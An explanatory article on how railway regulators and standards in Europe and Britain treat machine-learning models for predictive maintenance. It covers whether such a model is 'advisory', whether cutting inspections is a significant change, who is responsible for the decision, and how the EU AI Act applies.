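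Railway operators need to know the chance that a model will miss a real fault, which is 1 minus its sensitivity. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has a similar measure for safety functions that are needed no more than once a year. A function at safety integrity level (SIL) 1 may fail on between 1% and 10% of those occasions. This measure does not fit exactly, because a model that monitors a whole network will encounter far more than one fault a year.

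### Advisory tools and safety functions

Engineers often class a maintenance model as advisory, meaning that safety doesn't depend on it, which exempts it from most of the requirements above. This classification is sound as long as the old inspections continue. Suppose that on the line with ten cracks a year, inspectors find half of them in time, the model finds 90%, and their misses are independent. Before the railway introduced the model, inspectors failed to find five cracks a year in time.

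| Cracks missed per year | Model working | Model has silently failed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections kept | 0.5 | 5 |
| Inspections dropped | 1 | 10 |

With the inspections in place, a broken model can at worst return the line to its previous level of safety. Without them, the same software cuts missed cracks from five to one while it works, but a silent failure raises the number to ten.

The common safety method supports the same distinction, though it doesn't use the word "advisory". Its design targets apply only to a failure that could cause an accident without another failure. If an accident would also require another failure, the European Commission allows a less strict target, provided that barriers outside the system keep the risk at the same level. A barrier can be technical, operational or organisational, so a person who regularly walks the track counts as one. A railway that reduces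 those walks weakens the barrier that justified the less strict target and has to justify the target again.

An assessor could take a harder line and argue that a crack is not an additional failure, because the model exists to find cracks. On that reading, a missed crack on a line with no other check leads directly to a derailment, and the strict target applies. The wording permits either reading, so a railway would be wise to settle the question with its assessor before it cuts any inspections.

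The full process applies only if the change is significant. The regulation lists six criteria for judging significance, and they lead to very different results for the two uses.

| Criterion | Model added, inspections kept | Inspections halved |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | Inspectors can still find the fault | The fault may derail a train before the next check |
| Novelty | New to the railway | New to the railway, and so is relying on it |
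| Complexity | Mostly new sensors and software | Also new schedules, duties and deadlines |
| Monitoring | Inspectors' findings reveal what the model misses | Fewer findings to compare it with |
| Reversibility | Switch the model off | Find and requalify inspectors |
| Earlier small changes | Probably few | Each further cut adds to the last |

The last criterion matters because railways tend to reduce inspections gradually. A railway that cuts inspections from two a week to one, and later to two a month, has to consider the first cut when it judges the second.

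Unless a national rule defines which changes are significant, the organisation making the change decides by expert judgement. This is the weak point, because that organisation is usually also the one that saves money from the change. If it decides the change is not significant, it only has to document its reasons, and no independent assessor has to review them.

A railway can justify a significant change without meeting a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the old inspection schedule is a recognised code of practice, the railway can depart from it by showing that the new arrangement is at least as safe. It can also compare the model with a system already proven in use, as long as the functions, interfaces, operation and environment are similar. Evidence from a metro in a mild climate would therefore not be enough for a freight line with frozen ballast. When a model replaces an inspection,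 comparing it with that inspection seems much more sensible than setting an hourly failure rate.

ORR, Britain's rail regulator, favours a system that applies machine learning to video from train-mounted cameras, because it keeps workers off the track and makes maintenance more efficient. Both benefits come from sending fewer people to inspect the track, which makes it harder to describe the system as only advisory. In an interview on its *Artificial intelligence* page, the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, ties assurance to what the railway will do with a model's output and how important that function is. This implies that a new use needs a new assessment even if the model hasn't changed. The use of American track-measurement systems changed in this way in December 2025, when the regulator let railroads halve visual inspections.

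Calling a model advisory can also understate its role in safety even if no scheduled inspections are dropped, because an inspection influenced by the model's alerts is no longer an independent barrier. The International Railway Safety Council's *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence* (2026) introduces principles that RSSB developed for this kind of problem. They aim partly to stop AI systems from impairing the performance of the people who use them.

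Engineers can also design a system so that its safety does not depend on the model. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* describes a study that the safety-engineering company did for the International Union of Railways. A neural network classifies the track ahead as free from camera images, and a separate controller checks that result against fixed rules, such as the gauge and curvature of the path. Safety depends only on the controller. CLEARSY reports a working proof of concept, which is encouraging, but the company is assessing its own system.

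The method only partly carries over to maintenance. A simple program could block any proposal to postpone an inspection beyond a fixed maximum, or to lift a speed restriction before a qualified person has signed off. This would limit the damage from a bad prediction, but no fixed rule can confirm from the model's output that a rail has no crack.

### Who answers for the decision

EU law requires every vehicle to have an entity in charge of maintenance (ECM) before it runs on the network. The ECM, which may be the train operator, the wagon's owner or a specialist company, has the main responsibility for making sure the vehicle is safe to run. Its work has four parts: management, developing the maintenance plan, deciding when each vehicle comes in, and doing the maintenance. It can contract out everything except management. The infrastructure manager is responsible for track.

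Suppose an entity in charge of maintenance (ECM) postpones wheel overhauls because a supplier's model rates the wheels as sound. Under the common safety method, the ECM is the "proposer" of the change. It must judge whether the change is significant, manage the risks and ensure that its suppliers manage theirs. The independent assessor only gives an opinion, and the ECM decides how to respond, justifying any disagreement in writing. The ECM must then declare that it has brought all identified hazards to an acceptable level. It remains responsible for that declaration even if it buys a certified product or hires a careful assessor.

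The assessor must have access to the evidence, so a supplier contract that keeps the training data, test results and version history secret could leave the entity in charge of maintenance (ECM) unable to support its own declaration. Civil liability is separate, and a court could still hold the supplier liable after an accident.

These rules apply through the maintenance plan, even if nobody regards the model as a safety system. Europe's Rail (2025), the EU's railway research partnership, addresses this in a white paper on anomaly detection for train maintenance, which covers methods including the autoencoders described earlier. Railways that use such methods for safety-relevant work have to follow EN 17023, the standard for creating and changing maintenance plans, which refers back to the common safety method. If the model's output changes the plan, an ECM therefore can't avoid the risk assessment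 by calling the model advisory.

### Railways under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk, places few direct duties on railway suppliers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the Act as amended in July 2026. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under one of the EU laws listed in the Act and needs assessment by an outside body. The list includes the directive on railway interoperability, which governs the technical approval of trains and infrastructure.

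But railways are in Section B of the list, to which only a handful of the Act's articles apply. The Act's detailed requirements, on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight, do not bind railway suppliers directly. The Commission must take them into account when it writes future technical rules under the railway directive. That duty has applied since 27 July 2026, and the high-risk classification for such products will apply from 2 August 2028. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic, water and electricity but not railways.

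Cableways, such as cable cars, are in Section A, where the requirements apply directly. Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, oversees both cableways and railways. According to CRR's *Artificial Intelligence*, it already has a formal role under the Act for cableways but is only preparing for possible duties on railways.

The July amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency don't count. But the amended Act also treats a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a bearing model sold as a way to cut delays may still count, even though its stated purpose seems to exempt it.

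This second test depends on how the railway uses the model, which the supplier doesn't control. If the model fails while mechanics still examine every bearing, nobody is endangered, but the same failure could lead to a derailment if the railway later drops those examinations, even though the supplier's stated purpose is still to cut delays. Office software that only advises planners may fall outside the high-risk category in both cases, because it may not be a component of any product that needs approval. The common safety method is therefore likely to remain the more important law for predictive maintenance.

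### Guidance for machine learning in Europe and Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it kept the European Commission's common safety method after leaving the EU, so British railways face much the same questions about barriers and significance. ORR's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) rules out new technology-specific rules and expects railways to manage AI risks like any other safety risk. The plan promised a digital safety strategy by the end of September 2026, but none appears to have been published by early December. Updated guidance on how existing safety law applies to AI is due by the end of the year. A review for the government had found that few people in the industry knew about the existing guidance.

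The plan also cites the view of GBRX, the technology body for Britain's railways, that regulating AI doesn't require wholly new methods of assurance. But *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* argues that current standards don't fully address the problems specific to AI, and that railways need dedicated specifications. It says railways don't yet use AI for tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track because of the demand for high safety integrity levels.

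Each view is right about a different part of the process. Identifying hazards, listing barriers and naming a responsible organisation work the same way for a neural network as for a relay. Later, the safety case has to show that developers have controlled systematic faults, but the software standards include no accepted method of showing this for a trained model.

Several documents from 2025 and 2026 address parts of the gap. The German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004, cited in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), covers how to specify the conditions in which an automated railway system may operate. The same approach would be useful in maintenance, for example to limit a model to certain wagon types, speeds and temperatures. In Britain, RSSB's *Guidance to understand the implications for AI powered solutions in rail* presents the AI Change Toolkit, which helps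 railways assess AI-driven changes under the common safety method. Neither document sets a minimum sensitivity for a model that replaces an inspection, so the railway has to propose one and defend it to an assessor.
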